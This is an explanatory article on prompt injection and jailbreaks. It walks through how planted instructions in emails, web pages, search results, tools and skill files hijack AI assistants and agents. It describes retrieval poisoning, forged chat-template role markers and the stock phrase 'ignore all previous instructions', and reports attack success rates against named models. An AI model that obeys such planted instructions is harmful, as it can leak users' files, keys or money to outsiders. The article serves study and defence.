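# Adversarial Prompts and Prompt Injection: How They Exploit Each Stage of Prompt Processing

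## How a prompt is built and read

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which word is likely to come next. The text it receives is its prompt. In a chatbot or an office assistant, the prompt contains the user's question, standing instructions from the company behind the service, and material that software adds for the task, such as search results, documents or emails. An adversarial prompt is input crafted to make a model behave against the intentions of its developer or its user. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that should carry little or no authority.

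Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise her unread email. The assistant can list messages, open files and send mail in her name. One email is from a stranger, who asks a polite question about an invoice and then tells the assistant to send the firm's client list to an outside address. The assistant should mention this instruction in its summary, since it is part of what the stranger wrote, but should not send the list. This example is a variant of one in the programmer Simon Willison's *Prompt injection* (2023). The developer Justin Alvey had built a prototype that searched his mail and sent replies on his spoken orders. Willison asked what it would do with a message telling it to forward its owner's most interesting mail to an attacker and then delete the evidence.

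### The inbox request, stage by stage

When the worker presses Enter, the assistant's software collects the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new request. Each piece has a role, which is a label for its source. The usual roles are system for the developer's instructions, user for the worker's words, assistant for the model's replies, reasoning for the working notes that many models write before they answer, and tool for whatever a tool returns. The emails are not included until the model calls a tool to fetch them.

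A model reads its input as one continuous sequence, so the software uses a chat template to combine the list of labelled messages. The template is a fixed format that places the messages one after another, with markers to show where each begins and ends. These markers are usually special tokens, which the model's vocabulary reserves for structure. The role of each message is then indicated by a few symbols in front of it, which are part of the same sequence as the message itself.

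A tokenizer then splits the stream into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The resulting sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ occupies the context window, the single sequence of tokens that the model reads, which contains instructions, conversation and outside content together.

The network works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a vector learned in training that reflects how the token is used. A stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model, then revises these vectors one layer after another. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. Partway up the stack, the hidden state of the word "list" in the stranger's email can also encode, for example, that it is a list of clients and that the sentence asks for someone to send it. Researchers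 test what information hidden states contain by training a simple classifier on them, called a probe.

Information passes from one token to another through attention. For a token $i$ and a token $j$ at or before it in the sequence, a layer computes a weight

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the layer derives from the hidden states of the two tokens, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. Token $i$ then receives a blend of information from all the tokens up to its own position, in proportion to the weights. No term in the formula stands for the author of token $j$, or for that author's right to give orders. The same matrices produce these vectors for the developer's instructions and for the stranger's email.

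The model can still learn to treat the two differently. Role markers are also tokens, and attention can carry their information into the text that follows. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system text outranks user text and user text outranks tool output. But the model learns this ranking from examples, and the standard architecture does not enforce it.

After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state of the last token into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, $P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The software picks one entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each token of the answer becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

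The model outputs only text, which ordinary software then processes. The application displays text meant for the user and may turn parts of it into links or images. When text follows an agreed format for tool calls, a parser extracts the tool's name and arguments, and the software runs the tool. Alvey's prompt, which Willison reproduced in part, used examples to teach the model to write a short command when it needed to fetch mail. A model that calls tools in a loop, reading each result before its next step, is called an agent.

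The inbox request therefore goes through the stages more than once. On the first pass, the model writes a call that lists unread mail. The software fetches the five messages, wraps them in the template under the tool role, adds them to the sequence and runs the model on the longer text. The stranger's sentence enters the context window only at this point, as a few dozen tokens among perhaps several thousand. If the model then writes a summary, the worker reads it. If it instead writes a call to open the client list and another to send it, a parser with no further checks lets both through, because they are well formed and come from the assistant's own output, just as they would if the worker had asked for them.

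The same thing can happen without an attacker. A June 2024 entry in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025) describes a developer who connected a chatbot to the documentation for one of Willison's software tools and asked it about the meaning of life. The search step found nothing relevant and returned the closest passage, a usage example in which someone asks a model to play a witty gerbil, so the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

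### Injections and jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a direct injection, the attacker types the adversarial text to the model. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants it in content the model later reads, such as a web page or an email.

The stranger's message is an indirect injection but not a jailbreak, because sending files is part of the assistant's job and it would not refuse if the worker asked. Using an elaborate story to coax weapon-making instructions out of a bare model is a jailbreak but hardly an injection, because there is no other party's instruction to displace. Many attacks are both. For example, a user can type text that cancels the developer's system prompt in order to get forbidden content, or a planted web page can make a model write abuse.

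In a March 2024 entry in the same series, Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking by how the prompt is built. He reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join a trusted prompt to untrusted text, and defines jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters. His reason is practical. A detector trained on jailbreaks is trained to flag sinister requests, but an emailed request for an assistant to forward the latest sales figures contains nothing sinister and is harmful only because of who is asking.

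He concedes that jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Many chat applications keep part of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt also removes those rules, and techniques that researchers developed to get past refusals also work against defences meant for injections. He also doubted that he could still correct the usage, and standard references have not adopted his distinction. According to Pillar Security, a security vendor, jailbreaking is classed as a form of prompt injection in both the 2025 list of top risks from OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. This makes some sense, since both attacks work through crafted input. But a claim such as "blocks 95 per cent of prompt injections" could then refer to stories that coax a model into breaking its rules, to emails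 with planted instructions or to a mixture, and a buyer can't tell which without looking at the test set.

### From a Twitter joke to planted web pages

The weakness became known in 2022, when businesses were building services that sent GPT-3, an OpenAI model, a single string of text. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) says the company privately reported it to OpenAI on 3 May. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. Ten days after the report, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked in a post whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term, four months before he used it himself.

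Most people heard of the problem in September 2022, through Riley Goodside. He asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not follow them. A day after the first demonstration, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave prompt injection its name and explained that the attack worked because developers were building prompts by joining strings together.

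The same post records an early defence and an attack on it. Goodside proposed putting the untrusted text inside quotation marks, in a standard format for structured data. Brian Mastenbrook responded with text that imitated the end of the quotation and a finished translation, followed by an instruction written as if a new task had begun. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one designed or revised with knowledge of the defence.

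The first systematic measurements followed in November. Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, presented a framework that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts and used it to test GPT-3 for two failures. In goal hijacking, the model prints the attacker's phrase instead of doing its job, and in prompt leaking, it reveals the developer's instructions. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test. Over 35 sample applications, it was 58.6 per cent for hijacking and 23.6 per cent for leaking. These figures are now of historical interest only, but the hijacking rate was 13.8 per cent for the smallest GPT-3 variant and highest for the newest and most capable of the five tested. The rise was not smooth, and five models from one family are too few to establish a general rule. Still, the pattern fits the mechanism,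 because a model that is better at following instructions is, other things being equal, better at following the attacker's.

In the attacks described so far, the attacker types the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that this isn't necessary. Once an application fetches web pages or reads email, anyone who can write to those sources can add text to the prompt, and the victim is a user who typed nothing unusual. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications that ran GPT-4. In one case, which Willison retells, invisible text on a web page instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's name and pass it on through a disguised link. These examples showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would succeed.

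### What attackers are after

Many early attacks aimed only to change the model's task. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still sorts attackers' objectives into the two that Perez and Ribeiro tested, hijacking and leaking. A changed task can be hard to notice. Mark Riedl, an academic, added a line of white text to the white background of his profile page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing then did so in its answers about him. The stranger who sent the email could likewise ask for a summary that calls his invoice urgent, without requesting any file.

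Some attackers want forbidden content. In September 2022, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to say that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. They also got it to reveal its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude and to write as "we". Willison advises developers to treat such leaks as inevitable and their prompts as public.

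Willison showed how ChatGPT could leak a user's data. It queried a database through a plugin and returned a link whose address contained the records it had found, so a single click would have sent them to whoever ran the site. Willison typed the request himself, and his claim that an email could trigger the same sequence was a small extrapolation.

The remaining aim is unauthorised action, which covers the client list example. The two-part scheme of 2023 can classify it only as another "new goal", understandably, since most applications then could do little except print text. Greshake and colleagues already had a longer list that included fraud, intrusion into connected systems, worm-like messages that spread themselves, and sabotage that leaves the assistant unusable. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injection techniques, refers to a scheme of 22 objectives grouped under privacy, integrity and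 availability, but leaves them all out of its own classification. Separating objectives from techniques is useful because the sentence in the stranger's email could keep nearly the same form whether the stranger wanted a flattering summary or the file. As Willison argues, the amount of damage depends on what the application can access.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by joining a fixed string, such as "find the user whose name is", to whatever the visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a quotation mark that closes the name, followed by a command to delete the table, the database receives one string containing two commands and carries out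 both.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and supplies the name separately. Whatever characters the name contains, the database can only compare it with other names and never runs it as part of the command.

In September 2022, Willison hoped for something similar, an interface to GPT-3 with separate slots for instructions and data. A reader, Niel Thiart, told him that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and that it still followed instructions placed in the data slot. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he had added a note to the original post that prompts with parameters looked extremely difficult,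 perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

The stages of the inbox request show why. Two slots in the interface become one sequence in the context window, separated by markers, and the same layers process all of it. The assistant also has to understand an email to summarise it, including what its author wants done, whereas a database can handle a name without understanding it. The assistant uses the same machinery to work out what the email's author wants and what the worker wants.

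The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once suggested that prompt injection might be the SQL injection of the future, according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). Two years later, in December 2025, the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, called the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect the same kind of fix. Defences against SQL injection enforce a boundary between commands and values that already exists in the database. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour instructions over anything that resembles one in the data, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection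 can be.

This argument is based on the model's design, and the statement includes no experiment to support it. It shows that nothing in the standard architecture guarantees separation, but not how unreliable a learned separation must be. A model that resisted all but one attempt in a million would be much more reliable than GPT-3 was in 2022, even if neither came with a guarantee. David C's advice allows for this uncertainty. He recommends that developers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can persuade to misuse its privileges. He advises them to expect some attacks to succeed and to assume that an attacker could do as much damage through the model as with direct access to its tools. In the office worker's case, that means assuming the stranger can open her files and send mail in her name.

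## How attacker text enters the prompt

An application fills the context window in three ways. It adds some text at the start of every session, such as the system prompt and the tool descriptions. It adds other text when the user or the model asks for a particular item, such as a named file or this morning's unread mail. It finds the rest by search, comparing a request with a large collection and inserting the passages that match best. Outsiders can write to all three kinds of source.

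| Channel | Who can write to it | What makes the application load it |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's operator, and anyone who can post a listing, review or comment there | The model searches the web or opens the page |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The user asks about new mail, or a search of old mail returns the message |
| Shared document | Anyone with editing rights, or anyone who can share a file with the user | The user asks about the file, or a search of the user's files returns it |
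| Code repository | Its maintainers and contributors, and often anyone who reports a bug | A coding agent reads files, documentation or bug reports as it works |
| Tool description | The tool's developer | The software adds it at the start, whether or not the model uses the tool |
| Skill file | Whoever published the skill | The software adds a short description at the start, and the model opens the full file when a task seems to call for it |

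Gavish (2026) warns in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection in Google's office software may reach the company's Gemini model without any direct input from the user.

Outsiders can often write to a company's knowledge base, even though it looks like an internal source. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) gives the examples of product reviews and support tickets, which customers submit through forms. One planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, and a filter that checks only what users type will miss it.

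### How search picks the text

The usual name for answering from searched documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before anyone asks a question, the software typically cuts each document into passages, called chunks, and runs each chunk through an embedding model. This is a separate network that turns a whole passage into a single vector, and its training gives passages on similar subjects vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector $q$ in the same way and compares it with the vector $d$ of each chunk, usually by cosine similarity:

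$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The software inserts only the $k$ highest-scoring chunks from the collection into the prompt.

Suppose a month after the stranger's email arrived, the office worker asks which invoices are still unpaid. The assistant searches her whole mailbox and inserts the two best matches, so $k = 2$. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the question's vector be $(0.6, 0.8)$. All the vectors below have length 1, so the similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers.

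| Text in the mailbox | Vector | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's list of unpaid invoices | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| A supplier's payment reminder | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.80 |
| An invitation to lunch | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.60 |
| The stranger's order to send the client list, alone | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 |
| The same order after a polite question about an invoice | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 |

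If the stranger had sent only the order, the email would score 0.35 and be left out of the context window. With the polite invoice question in front, it scores 0.94, ranks second and displaces the supplier's reminder.

### Planting a document that search will find

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built an attack on this principle in *PoisonedRAG*. They chose target questions and a false answer to each, then wrote texts that had to rank among the top $k$ for their question and lead the model to the false answer once in the context window. These requirements can conflict, since a copy of the question would match perfectly but contain no answer. They therefore wrote each text in two parts, starting with one that would lead the model to the false answer even as its only context, then adding another to raise the similarity score.

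In one test, researchers added five such texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean ones. The model gave the false answer to 97 per cent of the target questions, while five earlier methods stayed below 70 per cent. The attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. The size of the database offered little protection because an application inserts only the top few texts into the prompt, and if it inserts five, five planted texts can take every place.

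The planted texts made false claims but gave no instructions, so this was not prompt injection in the strict sense. Zou and colleagues counted that as an advantage, because detectors look for instructions. But an attacker can put the same kind of matching text in front of an instruction. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reduced the number of planted texts to one per question and reported better results than existing attacks.

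Most earlier tests of planted instructions skipped the search step. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that some experiments put the malicious text in the latest email and had the user ask for that email, while others used a collection built around a single malicious text. When the researchers placed ordinary injections in 11 standard search collections, natural questions never retrieved the injected text.

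They then looked for a short prefix that would get any injection retrieved. Their program draws a batch of random token sequences, puts each in front of the injected text and measures the result's similarity to a target question with the embedding service. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, makes their tokens more likely at each position and draws a new batch. After enough rounds, a prefix of as few as ten tokens raised the retrieval rate to close to 100 per cent across the 11 collections and eight embedding models. The attacker needs no access to the collection or to the embedding model's internals, and the cost was as low as $0.21 per question with OpenAI's embeddings.

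The complete attack began with one email planted in a mailbox. When the user asked for a summary of mail on a common topic, a system of several agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ran code that sent out the user's SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to other computers, in more than 80 per cent of trials. A newer model might refuse the email's instructions more often, but the email would still be retrieved, because the embedding model picks it before the answering model reads it. A more serious limit is that the program tunes each prefix to one question, so the attacker has to guess roughly what the user will ask. That is easier for "how do I claim travel expenses" than for a question about a private project.

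Many deployed search systems follow the initial similarity search with a reranker, a second model that scores the results again. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that existing attacks became much weaker once the pipeline included chunking and reranking. One reason is that splitting a document in the wrong place can separate the matching text from the payload. The paper also presents an attack designed for both steps, which outperformed the older ones across a range of settings.

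Another possible defence is hybrid retrieval, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) recommends it, but attackers who optimised their text for both methods still succeeded in 20 to 44 per cent of attempts. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) found that five documents aimed at the question, at most 0.14 per cent of the collection, cut a standard score for the quality of hybrid search results from 0.465 to 0.183 on one dataset and from 0.267 to 0.160 on another. These scores don't measure how a model would respond to the damaged results.

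The attacker's knowledge of the collection also matters. In a case study on 156,000 documents from a network security company, *Semantic Chameleon* reports that attacks copied from another collection never worked, while attacks adapted to the new one ranked first or second every time. The study is preliminary, and its comparisons between collections rest on only 9 to 25 trials. According to recent benchmarks cited in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), success rates for a single attacker can mislead when several attackers compete for the same few places, as rival sellers might on a shopping query.

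A defender can also try to remove the planted text before it reaches the model. Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and neither was sufficient. Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, score each search result on its relevance, on signs of search manipulation and on how much it resembles an instruction, and quarantine those above a threshold. Combining these signals makes sense because the planted text must both match the search query and give the model an instruction. They set the threshold to remove no more than 0.5 per cent of clean results in a calibration set. But the test attacks came from the same four families of construction used in development. They claim success only within those families, and an adaptive attacker would try a different one.

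### Tools and skills that the user installs

Attacker text can enter the prompt through a tool the user installs, without having to rank in a search. Each tool comes with a description of what it does and when the model should call it. Many applications now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, so a developer unknown to the user may write text that stays in the context window throughout the session. In 2025, the security researcher Luca Beurer-Kellner and a colleague warned that attackers could hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack they called tool poisoning.

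A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes scripts, that an agent uses to do a specialised job such as making slides or handling payments. Users can write their own skills, but they usually install ones that other people have published in online marketplaces, and few read them closely. Agents that use skills often have access to the user's files, email and passwords.

In *SKILL-INJECT* (February 2026), Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues tested what happens when one of these files contains a malicious instruction. They took 23 skills and wrote 30 injections that no agent should ever obey, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's documents and sending the password elsewhere. They wrote another 41 that would be acceptable in some workplaces and harmful in others. They paired the injections with realistic tasks to make 202 test cases, which they ran on OpenAI,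 Anthropic and Google models in each company's own coding agent.

One context-dependent injection appears among the design tips in a skill for making presentations. It asks the agent to back up each edited file to "our central server", which belongs to the attacker. A real company could easily have such a rule, so the researchers ran these cases under three conditions: with no further guidance, with a system prompt policy authorising the action, and with one prohibiting it.

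With no guidance, agents carried out between 41 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the context-dependent injections. The paper's headline figure of "up to 80%" needs care, because Schmotz and colleagues call this condition ambiguous. An agent that follows a plausible backup rule in a skill its user installed is using the skill more or less as intended. The prohibiting policy is a fairer test. It generally lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero, and for some models it made little difference.

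There is no such doubt about the plainly harmful injections. In single attempts, Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5 per cent of them, Claude Opus 4.5 15.9 per cent, GPT-5.2 18.3 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 42.7 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 46.3 per cent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3 per cent. Haiku is the smallest of the three Claude models, so resistance did not simply increase with size. An attacker can also try different positions in the file. In a separate run, the researchers tried each of 36 injections on five different lines, and GPT-5.2 obeyed 38.9 per cent of them at least once. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 18.3 per cent because the two sets of injections differ.

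Attacks succeeded more often when the skill told the agent to run a script containing the harmful step than when the skill stated the step directly. The success rate rose from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for context-dependent injections and from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for plainly harmful ones, often because the agent ran the script without reading it. Adding a sentence to the skill's description also raised the success rate, from 26.1 to 43.7 per cent across three models that had a policy against the action, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives a slightly smaller gain. The software puts this description in the system prompt, which the instruction hierarchy ranks above everything else. Tool descriptions also load at the start, so they could plausibly have a similar effect, but the experiment did not test them.

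These injections are hard to separate from the rest of the file, which is also made up of instructions. Many defences look for commands in places that should contain only data, such as an email or a search result. A skill is supposed to contain commands, so a defender has to work out which are bad and may not be able to tell from the wording. The backup rule, for example, is harmless if the firm owns the server but is theft otherwise.

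Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to screen skills before installation. The models approved 88 to 99 per cent of the clean skills and caught most of the injected ones. But many rejected a skill even when the policy explicitly allowed the action. They judged an instruction by how suspicious it looked and gave too little weight to whether the user's organisation had authorised it.

### What is already on the public web

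Researchers built all the attacks above. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for attacks planted by other people. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 known phrases. They then used grouping and manual review to remove tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Two other sources, which scan internet-connected computers, brought the total to 15,387 injections.

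On Common Crawl, site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the injections on their own sites. Another 17.6 per cent were in material that other people had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in comments and similar posts. The table groups all 15,387 injections by apparent aim, and some count under more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
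| Disrupt the model's output, mostly with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of these injections were meant to annoy or block AI crawlers, and some to manipulate search results. The 13 attempts at theft targeted data such as the system prompt or stored secrets. The count is a minimum, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised and unfamiliar wording, and the archive contains no private email and little social media. An attacker could also show the injection only to AI agents and serve the archive's crawler a clean page.

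About 70 per cent of the injections were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in the page's code or the headers that a server sends with it. Whether such text reaches a model depends on how the application prepares the page. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models and asked for a summary. The models obeyed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs when the page was reduced to plain text, compared with 1.1 per cent when it kept its HTML. Reducing a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like any other. The rate was only 0.2 per cent when the models received the server's complete response, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mainly because the input was too long. Small models obeyed most often, in 8 per cent of plain-text runs. These experiments did not test agents with tools.

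Google described a similar search of Common Crawl in a post that Search Engine World's *Google Says Prompt Injection Moving From Theory Into Real Abuse* dates to 23 April 2026. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each passage and had people check the results. Many were pranks, such as hidden text asking an assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted better summaries of their pages or promotion over their competitors, and one tried to trap AI visitors on a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data or delete the user's files. These were mostly crude and seemed to come from individuals experimenting.

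Repeated scans showed a 32 per cent rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a sign of growing interest, but Google published no count, so the total may still be small. The figure also measures how many injections people planted, not how many worked.

Security companies have found more determined attempts. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes 24 injection attempts on one page selling supposed military glasses. They were meant to make an automated ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed reviewer. Data destruction made up 14.2 per cent of the attacker aims it identified, and it rates that aim as critical. But its ratings depend on what the attacker wanted, so hidden text telling an AI to delete its database is critical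 even if no model would obey it.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which Zscaler (2026) summarised in its July roundup, describes the clearest attempt to steal money. Attackers built a site that posed as documentation for a Python library and filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it. In hidden text, they told the agent that it could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, and gave a payment link. They also had ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites. Zscaler sent its own agent to the site, running it with 26 different models in a sandbox with no real money. The agent had a payment tool and no spending limit. Four models paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

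A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official address. No model accepted the fake when the agent also had the real site for comparison. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one set-up and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

The cryptocurrency address on the Python site had received payments, but they are not evidence that anyone's agent paid for the fake licence. Zscaler notes that the payments were larger than the amount the site asked for and may have come from earlier scams.

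## Forged role markers in the chat template

After the software fetches the stranger's email, the chat template places it in the conversation. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a common format in which each message starts with a special token, followed by the name of the role as an ordinary word, the text, and another special token to mark the end. In this format, the template labels the worker's request "user" and puts all five fetched emails in a single message labelled "tool".

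Suppose that halfway through his email, the stranger types the characters that spell the end marker, then the start marker, the word "user" and a request for the client list. The prompt then looks like a tool message that stops in the middle of his email, followed by a new message from the worker. Brian Mastenbrook's 2022 attack used the same trick by imitating the end of a quotation. But a forged role marker also exploits the instruction hierarchy. The stranger is passing his words off as the worker's, so a model that follows the hierarchy faithfully will obey them if the forgery succeeds.

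Special tokens should prevent this. Only the template should be able to insert them, and a tokenizer that meets the same characters inside an email should break them into ordinary tokens. But Zhan, Song and colleagues found in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models, turned all six markers they tried into real special tokens when the markers were placed in a user message or a tool result.

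### How much a forged template helps

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared ordinary injections with ones that forge role markers, using two benchmarks. AgentDojo plants injections in multi-step tasks such as banking and travel booking, and InjecAgent gives a model one poisoned tool result and checks whether it calls the attacker's tool. The ordinary attack told the model to ignore all previous instructions, then made the malicious request. The forged attack used the same words but wrapped the first part in the target model's own system markers and the request in its user markers. Across six open-weight models, whose weights and templates anyone can download, the average success rate rose from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo and from 15.13 to 45.90 per cent on InjecAgent.

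The effect varied widely between models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 51.4 per cent for GPT-oss-120b, but only from 1.0 to 17.2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, the rate for Grok-2 barely changed, from 16.5 to 17.7 per cent. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Grok-2's template has only a light separator between roles.

An attacker can also forge a whole conversation. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write seven-turn dialogues in which a user explains why some extra action is necessary and the assistant agrees to take it. With forged markers, these dialogues succeeded in 80.5 per cent of AgentDojo attempts on Qwen3-235B. With plain labels instead of markers, they succeeded in 60.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the ordinary attack. Much of the gain on that model therefore came from the dialogue itself.

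Developers of closed models do not publish their templates, but an attacker can use one from a related open model. On AgentDojo, the GPT-oss template raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 6.4 to 40.1 per cent, and the Grok-2 template raised it against Grok-3 from 8.2 to 37.0 per cent. The Gemma 3 template raised it against Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2 to 10.3 per cent.

A filter that deletes exact matches for role markers from tool results can be evaded by altering the markers. Chang and colleagues changed a tenth of the template's characters at random, and the damaged templates still beat the ordinary attack on all three models they tested. But when they respelled the template with look-alike Unicode characters, the advantage almost vanished. The success rate on Qwen3-235B fell from 54.8 to 17.5 per cent, the same as for the ordinary attack. Both edits change the characters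 and the tokens together, so the results don't show which the models were responding to.

### The same characters as one token or several

Zhan and colleagues found a way to change the tokens a model receives without changing the text. Qwen3's start marker is twelve characters long, and a tokenizer can turn it into either one special token or six ordinary ones. Both sequences decode to the same text, so a text log of the conversation looks the same either way. The attacker chooses the characters, but the defender decides which tokens they become, because the tokenizer runs on the defender's server.

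The planted text closed the tool message, opened a system message containing the attacker's instruction, and then reopened a user message. This text was encoded in three ways.

| Condition | Forged markers | Ordinary text in the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | One special token each | Encoded normally |
| Split | Several ordinary tokens each | Encoded normally |
| Matched | One special token each | Some words cut into extra pieces, so that the prompt is as long as in Split |

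The Matched condition is there because splitting a marker has two effects. It removes the special tokens, and it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer. An unusual division into tokens can change a model's behaviour even when the text stays the same, so a fall in success from Reserved to Split could have either cause. Matched and Split contain the same characters and the same number of tokens, and differ only in whether the markers are special tokens. Zhan and colleagues call the difference in attack success rate between them the identity gap:

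$$\Delta = \text{ASR}(\text{Matched}) - \text{ASR}(\text{Split})$$

If anything, the gap understates the effect, because the Matched condition splits words into pieces that the tokenizer would never normally produce. Any difficulty the model has processing them lowers the success rate for Matched and shrinks the gap.

The researchers tested four families of open-weight models on InjecAgent's two kinds of attack. A direct harm attack is meant to make the model call a harmful tool, and a data theft attack is meant to make it send out the user's data. Each row of the table covers 400 cases, which they ran three to five times. The "plain labels" column gives the rate for the same injection with words such as "System:" instead of markers. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points and was calculated from unrounded rates.

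| Model and attack | Matched | Split | Identity gap | Reserved | Plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 58.2 | 98.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, data theft | 99.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 99.5 | 53.4 |
| GLM-4.5, direct harm | 71.1 | 11.1 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.5, data theft | 92.7 | 27.2 | 65.5 | 92.3 | 8.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, direct harm | 84.8 | 26.2 | 58.6 | 85.0 | 31.1 |
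| Seed-OSS-36B, data theft | 78.6 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 76.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct harm | 83.4 | 75.3 | 8.1 | 84.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, data theft | 90.0 | 89.5 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 41.6 |

Matched stays within 1.7 points of Reserved in every row, so the extra tokens barely weaken the attack. Without the special tokens, attack success falls by 39 to 66 points on Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. On Llama and Seed-OSS, a forged template without special tokens works less well than plain labels. The gap was significant in every run of every row except data theft on Qwen3-8B.

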